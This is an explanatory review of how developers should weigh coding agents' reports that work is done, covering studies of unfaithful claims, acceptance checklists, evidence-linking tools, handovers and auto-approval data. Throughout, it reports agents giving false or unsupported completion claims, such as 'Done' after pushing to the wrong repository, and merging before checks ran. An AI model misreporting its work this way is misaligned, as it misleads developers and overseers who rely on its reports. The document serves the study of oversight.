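# Trust between developers and autonomous coding agents: when to believe a report that the work is done

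## What a coding agent reports and what well-placed trust in it means

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and takes other steps in a software project with little or no human input between steps. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, often turns to something else, and comes back to a work report, a message in which the agent describes what it did and what resulted. The developer may read nothing else before accepting the work. If the job runs over several sessions, the next agent may start from the same report. Coding agents are recent, but psychologists and engineers have studied people's trust in automatic systems for decades, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

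*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example of an incorrect report from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between real developers and coding agents. A user complained of errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that sets up the tables, and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program query them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent went back to the routine and found the cause only after the user objected. The routine discarded any chunk of SQL (the language that creates the tables) that began with a comment, and every chunk did.

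Anyone who opened the changed files would have seen the edit. But the agent's statement about its effect was false, and someone had to restart a server to find that out.

### What the agent leaves behind

Agents work in a loop. The software around the model, which developers call a scaffold, gives it the task and a set of tools. The model requests a tool call, such as reading a file or running a command. The scaffold carries out the call and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next call. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of another call. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found a median of 59 tool calls per session in the SWE-chat collection, which is more than most people will want to read.

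A session can leave three records. The stated plan describes what the agent is about to do, either in prose (first read the configuration, then change the handler, then run the tests) or as entries in a task list. The action log holds the tool calls and their results. The work report is the agent's account of what it did and what resulted. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the scaffold logs each call as it goes through, so it makes sense to check the other two records against the log.

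The log has its own weakness, though. The agent does not write it, but influences its contents by choosing which commands to run. In another session that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting, through a filter that kept only the summary line, which said that 236 files had been checked and no fixes applied. The agent then reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error. Biome can print the same summary line alongside error messages, which the filter would have removed, so the log was accurate but could not show whether the code was clean.

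A log can confirm some kinds of claims in a work report better than others. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to extract and sort 20,641 claims from the reports in their sessions. About 63% were action claims (the agent edited this file, pushed that branch), 32% were outcome claims (the bug no longer occurs), and 5% were claims that the agent had not done something (it left the configuration alone).

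To check an action claim, a reader looks for the matching entry in the log. If the agent reports that it created a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of changes, the log should contain the command that created it. In one session with such a claim, the log contained only commands that inspected an existing test run and read some files. To check a claim of non-action, such as not touching a file, the reader confirms that no entry touches it. This works well enough when each command names its target. But a command that runs a script can alter files it doesn't name, so finding no such entry is good evidence but not quite proof.

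Outcome claims are the hardest to confirm because the log records the agent's steps, while an outcome is a condition of the software. The log provides evidence of an outcome only if the agent took a further step to test for it. In the database case, an entry for the edit would confirm that the agent added the new calls, but not that the tables existed. To confirm the outcome, the reader needs a second entry showing the check, and sometimes there is none. One agent reported that all tests passed in a session where the only commands it had run were text searches over the test files.

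Even when a check has run, it has to fit the claim. When Yang and colleagues used later checks to judge an earlier claim, they counted only checks of the same target, under the same conditions and in the same state of the code. A test of yesterday's version does not settle a claim about today's. Outcome claims are also the ones people act on. Developers merge a change because they think the bug is gone, not because the agent edited a file.

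### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on research with pilots, ship crews, plant operators and others, gives the standard definition of trust. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. A developer who trusts a coding agent expects it to do what they asked and to report truthfully on what it did.

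Reliance is a behaviour, which here means acting on the agent's work or report without checking it. People's reliance often doesn't match their trust, because workload, time pressure and confidence in their own skill also affect what they do. A developer with little faith in an agent may still merge its fix unchecked when short of time, and a colleague who trusts it completely may read every line because company rules require a review.

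An agent's trustworthiness is how reliable its work and reports are. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and that trustworthiness. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that is higher than the system deserves and "distrust" for trust that is lower. They add two refinements that matter for work reports: resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function and moment or to the system as a whole. A developer might reasonably take the agent's word that it renamed a function but not that the payment system works in production, so one general level of trust will be wrong for one of those claims.

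Lee and See divide the grounds for trust in automation into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its track record. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people use it as the designers intended. Between people, purpose corresponds to goodwill, including whether the other party has a motive to lie. In their view, automation has no intentions of its own and embodies those of its designers. For a coding agent, performance would be its record of finished tasks and accurate reports. Process would include whether it runs the relevant tests before declaring success, and purpose would be what its developers trained it to do. Most developers who use an agent have some evidence about its performance, can get evidence about its process by opening the log, and know very little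 about its purpose. This is a concern because Lee and See also report that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile.

Badly calibrated trust leads to two errors, which Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) calls misuse (overreliance) and disuse (neglect or underuse). In one of Lee and See's examples, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite error and rejected automatic controllers altogether.

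In a software team, overuse might mean that an agent reports a security fix is live and the release manager closes the ticket without anyone checking which version the servers are running. Underuse might follow a bad week of false reports about database work. The team stops giving the agent any tasks, including the routine library updates it had been handling well, and a developer now spends two days a month doing them by hand. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term abuse for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. A company would fit this description if it switched every project to auto-approve, so that agents act without asking, and left its developers to review whatever came out.

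Misuse and disuse are measurable, at least in principle. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection with an automatic aid, computed misuse as the share of the aid's wrong cues that people accepted, and disuse as the share of its correct cues that they rejected. The same fractions carry over to completion claims:

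misuse = false completion claims accepted ÷ false completion claims received

disuse = true completion claims rejected ÷ true completion claims received

Suppose a team receives 100 completion claims, 20 of them false. It accepts 15 of the false claims and rejects 8 of the 80 true ones. Misuse is then 75% and disuse 10%, even though the team decided correctly on 77 of the 100 claims. The team can calculate these rates only if it knows which claims were false, and a false claim that nobody checks is counted as true. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* had the same problem. Assessing calibration directly requires independent evidence of how well the system performs. The study had none, so it asked users whether they thought their own trust was well placed.

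How much evidence a claim needs also depends on who relies on it and what happens next. In *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a developer who relies on an agent, an agent that relies on another agent's output, and an organisation that relies on what agents produce. Their example is a patch that fixes a failing test. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, it has to be correct and fit the surrounding code, and the developer will catch it if it does not. If the agent commits the same patch without review, a subtle error may go unnoticed until something fails in production. The consequences of failure then matter more, and so does the agent's consistency, because it will make the next such decision alone too. The framework is conceptual and has not yet been tested, and it assumes reviewers catch more than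 they do. Still, it seems right that the same patch needs more evidence when nobody reviews it.

### When the system writes its own account

People can seldom observe automation directly. Lee and See point out that they usually see it through a display, and their advice to designers is largely about what to show there. For example, someone decided that a gauge should show pressure and connected it to a sensor. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue that coding agents break this arrangement because the process that does the work also generates the description of it.

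A gauge and a pump tend to fail for different reasons, so a working gauge can expose a broken pump. An agent's report is much less independent of the work it describes. In the database case, the agent got the setup routine wrong, and the same mistake seems to have gone into both the code and the report's description of it. Reading the report more carefully would not have helped the user.

Reports can also be persuasive for reasons that have little to do with their accuracy. Lee and See found that trust tends to rise when people see concrete details that are consistent and clearly organised, and that it often depends on surface features with no obvious link to what a system can do. Language models write tidy, detailed summaries whether or not the work succeeded. Yang and colleagues report that unfaithful claims often appear alongside genuine edits, passing checks and successful pushes. A developer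 who spot-checks two statements and finds both accurate therefore has weaker evidence for a third than they might think.

Lee and See distinguished trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from trustable automation, which lets people judge correctly when to rely on it. They thought a simpler, less capable system might sometimes be the better choice because it is more trustable. For many teams, an agent that completes 80% of its tasks and reports which ones it failed would be more useful than one that completes 90% and reports success on every task, because the team would know which tasks to check.

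### Unfaithful claims and lies

Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful when it is a false or unsupported statement about the agent's own actions and results, and they found at least one in more than a third of the reports they sampled. The term describes how a claim compares with the records, whatever its cause. A list of tool calls cannot establish that an unfaithful claim is a lie, because a lie also requires the speaker to believe the statement is false and intend to mislead.

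An unfaithful claim can turn out to be true, since missing evidence does not make a statement false. In one SWE-chat session, an application played no sound. The agent delegated an assessment, which suggested that one audio component might not be receiving a signal. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that the component's output carried no audio. Nothing in the session isolated that component as the cause, though it may have been.

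Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich interpret the unsupported claims in their own sample similarly. They think the agent may well have believed it had reached the state it described, and wrote as if it had observed that state. They add that their data do not show intent. The data do not rule it out either.

The cause makes no difference to a developer deciding whether to merge, because the tables are missing either way, but it does matter for the remedy. A check that catches hasty inference may not catch an agent that has learned to get past checks, and a fault that comes from training may call for different training. Faithfulness is also separate from success at the task, since an agent can leave a job half done and report that accurately.

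### Three views and what divides them

There are three broad views of how to handle an agent's claim that its work is done. The first is that nobody should accept the claim without independent evidence, however good the agent's record. The second is to treat the agent more like a new colleague and give it more freedom as people gain experience with it. The third is that model developers should reward accurate reports in training until they count as evidence. These views can be combined, and Yang and colleagues recommend both routine checks by reviewers and a separate score for reports in training and evaluation. Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how often reports are false, what they leave out, whether developers who catch an agent misreporting delegate less, and whether their trust returns. If passing tests and a human review do not show that work is complete, demanding evidence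 will achieve less than intended unless another model can check the report reliably. Training may also fall short, because an agent might learn to satisfy the scorer instead of reporting accurately. Every check takes time, so someone has to decide which claims are worth checking.

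## The view that no claim of completion should be accepted without evidence

The first view starts from how agents write work reports. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a book-length review of how to evaluate and operate these systems, points out that an agent writes a progress message from whatever its context holds at the time, including tool output, checklists, earlier messages, and summaries of earlier attempts. The message "is not an independent measurement of the workspace" (the files and branches the agent works on). If the context is stale, an agent can describe it accurately and still be wrong about the code.

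Jarmak therefore treats every report of finished work as a hypothesis, and wants an observation "with different provenance" before anyone accepts it. For a code change, that usually means a diff (a line-by-line listing of what changed) and tests run from the branch under review. For a change to a cloud service, it means reading back the current settings. A second summary from the same agent adds nothing, because it draws on the same context as the first. In Jarmak's scheme, an agent's own report can move an attempt only as far as "outcome ready", and going further requires independently observed evidence. An agent's good track record makes its report more likely to be true, but the report still needs to be checked.

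Jarmak cites a set of 1,750 runs covering 50 tasks and four models. One model submitted work in every trial, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them. Because the model always submitted work, the fact that it had done so was no evidence that it had solved the task.

Willison (2025), in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, holds developers responsible for proving that their code works. He objects to engineers who send colleagues huge untested pull requests and expect the reviewers to find the faults. He requires developers to test a change both by hand and with an automated test. In the manual test, the developer puts the system into a known state, uses the change, and checks that it has the intended effect. The automated test, written afterwards, should fail if the change is removed. He wants coding agents to do both before they hand anything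 over, though the developer remains responsible for the result. He also wants the evidence in the pull request, for example as terminal commands with their output or a screen recording.

Some developers write this rule into the agent's instructions. skills.sh's *verification before completion*, a set of instructions that an agent can load, forbids completion claims "without fresh verification evidence". The agent must have run a command in the same message before it can say that the command passes. The rule helps by putting a check in the action log, where a reader can find it, but only if the agent obeys. An agent that obeys can still misread the result, as happened when an agent reported "All clean" after a filtered Biome run.

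In *Babysitting the Agent*, Meiklejohn (2026) complains that an agent runs the easy checks, takes a screenshot, writes its summary and stops at "the moment where the appearance of finishing is defensible", leaving him to find what is missing. That is one developer's experience, but *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes something similar in a collection of reported safety incidents. Bug fixing and setup or configuration accounted for over 65% of the incidents, which often involved misleading signs of completion when the agent should have stopped. The collection includes only confirmed failures, so it cannot show how often this happens in typical tasks.

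Nobody has tested the rule very well. Jarmak lists two sources for distrusting self-reports, a practitioner's anecdote and a large analysis of developer sessions, and grades neither as strong evidence. Neither compares teams that demand evidence with teams that don't. The case for the view rests mostly on the argument about provenance, which shows that a report cannot confirm itself but not that confirming every report is worth the effort.

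### The acceptance procedure

Jarmak, Willison, and Yang and colleagues each describe parts of a procedure for accepting an agent's work. Together, the parts make up eight steps.

1. Fix the criteria before work starts. They should be conditions that someone can observe, such as "the pull request shows no conflicts". In one SWE-chat session, a user wanted a dropdown for choosing a domain. The agent changed one form, passed a build and reported "All changes are in place", but separate controls on the same page still used text boxes. A list of the controls, written beforehand, would have exposed the gap.

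2. Record the starting revision. A revision, or commit, is a saved state of the code with its own identifier. If the starting and final revisions match and there are no unsaved edits, the agent has changed nothing.

3. Split the report into claims. A single word such as "Done" implies that the agent has met every part of the request, so the list should include claims the report makes only by implication.

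4. Tie each claim to a log entry, a diff or a fresh observation. Some inferences are safe without a separate check. Yang and colleagues accepted a claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because the file was absent beforehand, the command succeeded, and creating that file is a normal effect of it.

5. Run the tests from the recorded revision in a clean environment. A fresh copy excludes files that exist only on the agent's machine. As skills.sh insists on fresh evidence for each claim, so Talvinder, in *A Green Build Is Not a Working AI Product*, insists on one fixed version throughout: a fix that lands after a check creates a new candidate, and the relevant checks have to follow it.

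6. Try an input that should fail. If the agent claims that a service now validates its input, Jarmak has the checker send invalid input and watch the service reject it. Willison's requirement that a test should fail without the change serves a similar purpose, since a test that passes either way is no evidence for the change.

7. Confirm that the change reached its destination. The answer should come from the system that holds the result: the hosting site for a pull request, the server for a deployment, the database for a new table. It should also identify the version. In one session, an agent pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy". The healthy result was real but named an older commit, and the new build had not started.

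8. Record what nobody checked. Another agent tested a plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the real application, and assured the user that it would start normally. It hung on the next try. Yang and colleagues suggest a report that gives the successful mock test and says that startup in the real application "remains to be checked".

### A merge that went to the wrong repository

Yang and colleagues' case r6748 shows what the steps can and cannot catch. A pull request's changes conflicted with others made to the same code. The agent merged the two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done."

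The pull request came from a fork, a contributor's own copy of the repository, and tracked a branch there. The agent had instead pushed to a new branch in the main repository. The merge existed and the push had worked, but the pull request had not changed. The user noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts.

| Step | Result in r6748 |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the criteria | Misses the error by itself, but "the pull request shows no conflicts" would tell the checker where to look |
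| 2. Record the starting revision | Misses it if the record covers only the local code |
| 3. Split the report into claims | Brings out the implied claim that the pull request now contains the merge |
| 4. Tie claims to evidence | Finds a push, but misses the error unless the checker compares its target with the pull request |
| 5. Run the tests again | Misses it: the merged code would most likely pass again |
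| 6. Try an input that should fail | Misses it: the problem is not in how the code behaves |
| 7. Confirm the destination | Catches it: the pull request does not point to the merge commit |
| 8. Record what nobody checked | Catches nothing, but would warn the user that the pull request was unchecked |

The seventh step catches the error by comparing the identifier of the latest commit on the pull request, which the hosting site can provide, with that of the merge commit. The two should match. More tests of the code would not have helped, whether there were 225 or 2,000, because passing tests were evidence for a different claim.

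The agent used the same comparison to guide the repair. After the user objected, it tried pushing to the branch name it expected, but the pull request still did not change. It then found that it had been pushing to the wrong repository. It added the fork as a destination, pushed the merge commit there, and confirmed that the pull request pointed to that commit and could merge cleanly. If the agent had treated its second push as proof, it could have reported "Done" again while the pull request remained unchanged.

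In another session, an agent pushed a fix and said that it was "already on that PR". The branch contained the fix, but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent wrote it. A checker would have needed to look for the commit in the merged code, because looking only at the branch would have seemed to confirm the claim.

The destination check can also miss failures. In the database case, the agent's edit could have reached every server and still left the tables missing.

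### Linking each claim to the call behind it

Doing the fourth step by hand is slow because the relevant entry may be anywhere in a log of dozens or hundreds of calls. Several research tools try to keep each claim linked to its evidence so the reader doesn't have to search for it.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue that an action claim can link to the call that performed it, but an outcome claim has to link to the action that verified the outcome. In the database case, the outcome claim would link to a later query that listed the tables, not to the edit that added the setup calls.

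One suggestion is for an interface to mark every outcome claim that has no verifying action in the log, so that a reviewer can see the gap without searching for it. Some claims cannot be linked to a verifying action at all. Reports gave figures such as "modified 39 files" where the log had a handful of edits and a commit, and nothing in the session could confirm the number.

In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) build a claim-to-evidence graph, which connects each claim to the files, commands and checks behind it. Their software runs alongside the agent and copies the session's messages, tool calls and results. Ordinary code sorts these into trace records, which keep their original order and link back to the transcript. A language model then groups the records into units, such as a command with its output, and the units into phases of work, such as inspection, editing and validation. It also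 adds labelled connections, so a change can be *checked_by* a test, and the test result can *support* a claim. A reviewer can follow these connections back from a claim to the original records.

In a trial on NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs, an agent was asked to add a function that finds a shortest path through a given series of points in order. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how existing functions handle points that don't exist, added a guard for that case, wrote a test for it and ran the tests again. Its final message mentioned one passing run. In the graph of the agent's work, a reviewer could see that the first run covered the ordinary paths and that the added test covered the guard. This is more useful than a statement that the tests passed, because it lets the reviewer ask which behaviour no test covered.

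However, the graph can be wrong. The trace records do not depend on the model that inferred the groups and connections above them, but Kim and colleagues warn that this model can leave things out or draw a wrong link. A connection labelled *supports* is therefore another claim to check, at least when much depends on it. Kim and colleagues demonstrated the system on two sessions and did not measure whether it helps reviewers find more errors.

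Another approach has the agent write down its evidence as it composes the answer. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a model to attach a provenance record to each sentence. The record names the tool call, the part of the output that supports the sentence, and the relation between them: quotation, compression (a faithful shortening) or inference. A verifier then gives each record three scores of 0 or 1 and multiplies them:

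validity = call exists × cited output is genuine × output supports the sentence

A single zero makes the record invalid, and if any record is invalid, the whole answer gets no training reward. For their training data, Yu and colleagues also removed each piece of cited evidence and generated the answer again. If the answer and its records stayed the same, they discarded the example, because the citation had probably not affected the answer. This is much like checking that a test fails when someone removes the code change.

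On questions about images, which the model answered with tools such as text recognition and a calculator, the trained model reached 93.61% on the paper's measure of traceability. This is no reason to expect the same figure in coding. Software can check fairly easily that a cited call exists and that its output contains the quoted text, but deciding whether the output supports the sentence takes judgement, and the hard cases in coding depend on that judgement. The method also requires at least one record for every sentence, so a coding agent might cite its own edit as evidence for an outcome it never checked, when the right entry would be "no evidence yet".

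### When another agent inherits the claim

A developer who reads a false claim may notice that something is wrong, but an agent that resumes the work usually has less information to check the claim against, because the earlier report may be its main source for what has happened so far.

*My AI Agent Said It Was Done. It Hadn't Done Anything* (2026), a developer's account in the Push to Prod newsletter, describes such a failure. His system gave each task its own worktree, a separate working copy of the code, and told agents to commit only after the tests passed. One agent did most of its task but ran out of turns before it wrote the tests, so it committed nothing. The system then deleted the worktree. The resumed agent received a clean copy of the code and an almost complete checklist. It put off one of the two remaining steps, ticked off the other and reported success on an empty branch.

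The checklist and the clean worktree seemed consistent, but both came from the same failed run. Jarmak also uses this case, but says the first attempt had made no changes. The developer says the agent had done a good deal of work and the system lost it. The difference matters for the repair, because checking the branch would have exposed the false claim but would not have recovered the work.

He made both kinds of change. A failing task now commits whatever work it has done, and the system keeps old worktrees for a while. A resumed agent has to compare the checklist with the branch before it continues. Each attempt also gets its own identifier, because the resumed run had overwritten the first run's logs. Jarmak recommends much the same but is warier of committing unfinished work, which may include insecure or untested code, and advises keeping it somewhere private until someone has reviewed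 it.

Jarmak uses the term "reconciliation" for the comparison a new agent makes when it resumes a task. The agent reads the actual branch, compares it with the recorded starting revision, and repeats any checks its next decision depends on before it uses the checklist. A clean worktree can mean that an earlier agent saved its work or that it did nothing, and the revision history can show which.

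Handovers also happen within a single job, where a main agent may give part of the work to a second agent and receive only a short summary. In the silent-audio case, the main agent's final report left out the doubt expressed in the delegated assessment. A false number can last longer if an agent writes it to a file. One agent created four task files and reported that the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. The wrong total was also in the project's status file, so correcting it there required a pull request.

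Yang and colleagues propose that handover records list established outcomes, with their evidence, separately from pending checks. A correction should identify the claim it replaces, keep the part that was right and list the remaining work. This would have helped in the audio case, where the suspected component belonged among the pending checks. Nobody has yet tested whether such records change what the next agent does.

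Agents that work in parallel need similar care, even when each has its own worktree. In a system that Jarmak built, a controller gave several agents the wrong starting revision. An automatic guard blocked one commit, but other agents had already begun work. Jarmak's repair inspected each workspace instead of relying on the agents' opinions. The system let workspaces on the right revision continue and rebuilt those on the wrong branch from the correct revision if they had nothing to save. If a workspace contained work that the system could not safely move, it stopped with a visible error.

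### Checking at the speed of the agent

The obvious objection is that people cannot do all this as fast as agents produce work. Kim and colleagues, who favour close auditing, acknowledge that the bottleneck shifts from producing results to checking them. Jarmak writes for large organisations where reviewers were scarce before agents arrived and the full set of tests may take too long to run on every change. If a person had to carry out eight steps for every "Done", the team would lose much of the time that delegation saved, and busy reviewers would probably start to skip steps.

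Supporters of this view argue that software can do most of the checking. The scaffold can record revisions. A build server, which compiles and tests code automatically, can fetch the exact commit and run the tests in a clean copy. A short script would have caught the error in r6748 by comparing two identifiers. Matching claims to log entries can only partly be automated with simple rules. In the study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, such rules, like looking for a named file, produced 45.2% of the verdicts. Nearly all the rest came from a language model, whose own reliability is open to question.

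Automated checks need maintenance, though. Meiklejohn added 52 guardrails in fourteen days, each in response to something the agent had just done. One blocked code from leaving his machine unless it met a condition. Such guards are useful, but Git, the usual system for tracking code changes, lets a user skip some of them with a single option. The Push to Prod developer deliberately uses that option when he saves the work of a failed task. A check that matters should therefore also run somewhere the agent cannot switch it off.

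A gate can also pass a change that nothing has checked. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, describes an agent that opened pull requests and merged them in the short gap before the automated checks began. The merge button was green because no check had failed yet. Some checks later failed on code already in the main branch. The gate should have required a named check to pass on that exact commit and treated a missing result as a failure.

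People still have to decide what the work must achieve, which implied claims matter and how closely to check them. Yang and colleagues advise reviewers to concentrate on claims that determine what a team accepts, merges, deploys or builds on. In one of their reports, a comparison was still usable despite a miscount, but a team that mistakenly believed a fix was in a merged pull request could ship a release without it. When the full tests are too slow to run each time, a team has to choose which work to check most closely, and many will be tempted to choose by how well the agent has done so far.

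## The view that autonomy should grow with experience

The second view is that developers should treat an agent like a new colleague. They check its work closely at first, then deliberately check less as it proves reliable, and still step in when something looks wrong.

Part of the argument is that asking for permission too often wastes developers' time. Many agents stop for approval before they run a command or change a file. A developer who answers 100 such prompts a day, at ten seconds each, spends nearly 17 minutes on them and interrupts other work 100 times. Almost all the commands are harmless, so most of that effort prevents nothing. The prompts may even make things worse, because people who see a long run of harmless requests stop reading them and approve the dangerous one too. A developer who approves fewer actions individually and watches for trouble instead might catch more problems.

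Experience should also make trouble easier to recognise. After a few hundred sessions, a developer may know that the agent handles library updates well but does badly on long database jobs, and can let it work alone on the first and supervise it closely on the second. Lee and See wanted trust to have this kind of resolution, but a new user doesn't yet know enough to make such distinctions.

### What experienced users do differently

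The largest body of evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the API through which other companies' software uses the models.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run on full auto-approve in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn is a stretch of work that lasts until the agent finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it.

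Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and advises policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action. It adds that this approach suits software unusually well, because developers can test and compare the results before releasing them.

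Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. It does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments.

### What the figures show about calibration

These figures describe reliance. To measure calibration, Anthropic would have needed to know how many of the actions that users let through were wrong, and how many of the runs they stopped were fine. Two users who both auto-approve 40% of their sessions and interrupt 9% of turns would look the same in the data, even if one stops the agent whenever it goes wrong and the other stops it more or less at random.

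Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had enough help to carry on alone. So perhaps a third of interruptions involved a person noticing a problem with the work.

The rise from 5% to 9% may also overstate how much more closely experienced users watch. Someone who approves each step can reject a bad one at the prompt, which does not count as an interruption, so the total number of times a user steps in might not have risen. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and that Claude Code at that time asked for approval by default, so some people may just have changed a setting they never liked.

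The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The auto-approval figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February must have averaged about five a day. People that enthusiastic were probably more willing than most to delegate.

Anthropic's data on its own staff come closer to measuring calibration. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Supervision decreased as performance improved, as this view recommends. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and it could have counted a convincing false success as a real one.

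The API data support this view less well. People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Even so, people seem to supervise agents least on complex tasks, where mistakes are likely to be hardest to spot.

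The study leaves out the step that matters most for work reports, which is deciding whether to believe a completion claim once the work is over. Auto-approve concerns only permission before an action. A developer can let an agent run freely and still test everything it delivers, or approve each command by hand and then believe "Done" without checking. In the case of the missing database tables, a user watching live would have had little reason to interrupt, because the edit looked plausible and the agent made the false statement afterwards.

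### Auto-approval as the default

In August 2026 Anthropic went further, announcing that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode unless the user had chosen another setting (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In auto mode, an automatic classifier checks each tool call before it runs. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and to allow the rest. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

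Anthropic mainly argues that manual approval had largely stopped working. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence by itself, because most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful reader would approve too, as the company acknowledges. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem willing to say no when they have something worth reading.

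A research vendor ran an experiment for Anthropic that gives stronger evidence. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the claim that constant checking dulls attention. However, the environment was artificial and the testers had nothing of their own at risk, so developers might take more care on real projects.

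Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of production-level severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

The company has a commercial interest in this view because it sells the agent, and it promotes auto mode partly as a way to leave its models running for hours on large tasks. It reports that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests, but teams that adopted the setting early may have been more productive anyway. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

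The new default also departs from the view it appears to support. In February, Anthropic described auto-approval as something people extend gradually as their trust grows. Since August, a developer can have it in their first session, with no record to go on. The classifier now takes the place of experience, but it only judges whether an action is dangerous. A classifier of this kind would probably have allowed the misdirected push in r6748, because the push harmed nothing, and would not have checked whether the "Done" that followed was true. Usage data will also become harder to interpret, since a user in auto mode may simply not have changed the setting.

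### How developers supervise in practice

Interviews can bring out the reasons behind the clicks that usage data record. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. They found four kinds of supervision, which take place at different points in a task.

Before giving the agent a task, developers wrote standing instructions about the project, forbade certain libraries, or kept a list of things the agent must never delete. They varied a lot in how much of this they did, and one admitted to using the default settings without exploring alternatives.

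Next, developers draft a plan with the agent, question its choices and break the job into small pieces that they can test separately. If the agent keeps misunderstanding, a developer writes the crucial code by hand and gives it to the agent as a starting point. They put in this effort early because it saves review and repair later.

The developers rarely monitored agents live. When they did look at the log or the agent's reasoning, they mostly glanced at it, and they relied on signs such as an unusually long run to spot problems. Intervening did not always help. One developer found that a redirected agent failed to get back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

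They mostly described reviewing the work after the run, by reading diffs, running tests or asking another model for its opinion. They reviewed more carefully when the stakes were higher. One was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype, while another read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of experienced users who watch and step in. One reason may be that these developers delegated small tasks that finished quickly, leaving little to watch. They may also supervise more than usage data suggests, because writing a good instruction file or reviewing the code later is not recorded as an approval or an interruption.

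Careful review takes a long time, so the developers relied on rules of thumb. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, and treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and method names for anything odd. In an unfamiliar language or library, they tended to trust the agent because they couldn't judge its work. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed.

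Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these rules as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. That seems fair, but the rules mostly rely on material the agent wrote, including its plan, its summary and often its tests. Trusting the agent with unfamiliar work also gives it the most freedom where the developer has the least experience, which is the reverse of what this view recommends. The sample was also small and unusual. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the researchers' company, and all were regular users with professional reasons to make agents work.

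### A survey of 203 developers

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked a larger group similar questions. They surveyed 203 developers, most of them in the United States, in August and September 2026. Respondents had used coding agents for a median of 12 months, and half used them every day.

The developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in eleven activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. More of them gave a 4 or 5 to testing (53%) and documentation (51%) than to security and compliance (39%) or planning (34%). But the ratings for each activity ranged from 1 to 5, and even in testing 12% kept the agent under close supervision.

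Wu and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in autonomy came from developers and how much from activities. Differences between developers in the autonomy they gave agents overall explained 27.6% of the variance in the survey. Differences between activities, which would be large if every developer supervised security work closely and let agents write documentation alone, explained 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% is a mixture of personal patterns (one developer might trust agents with tests but not planning, and another the reverse), unmeasured influences, and noise. Developers may well distinguish between tasks, but they don't agree on which ones deserve more autonomy.

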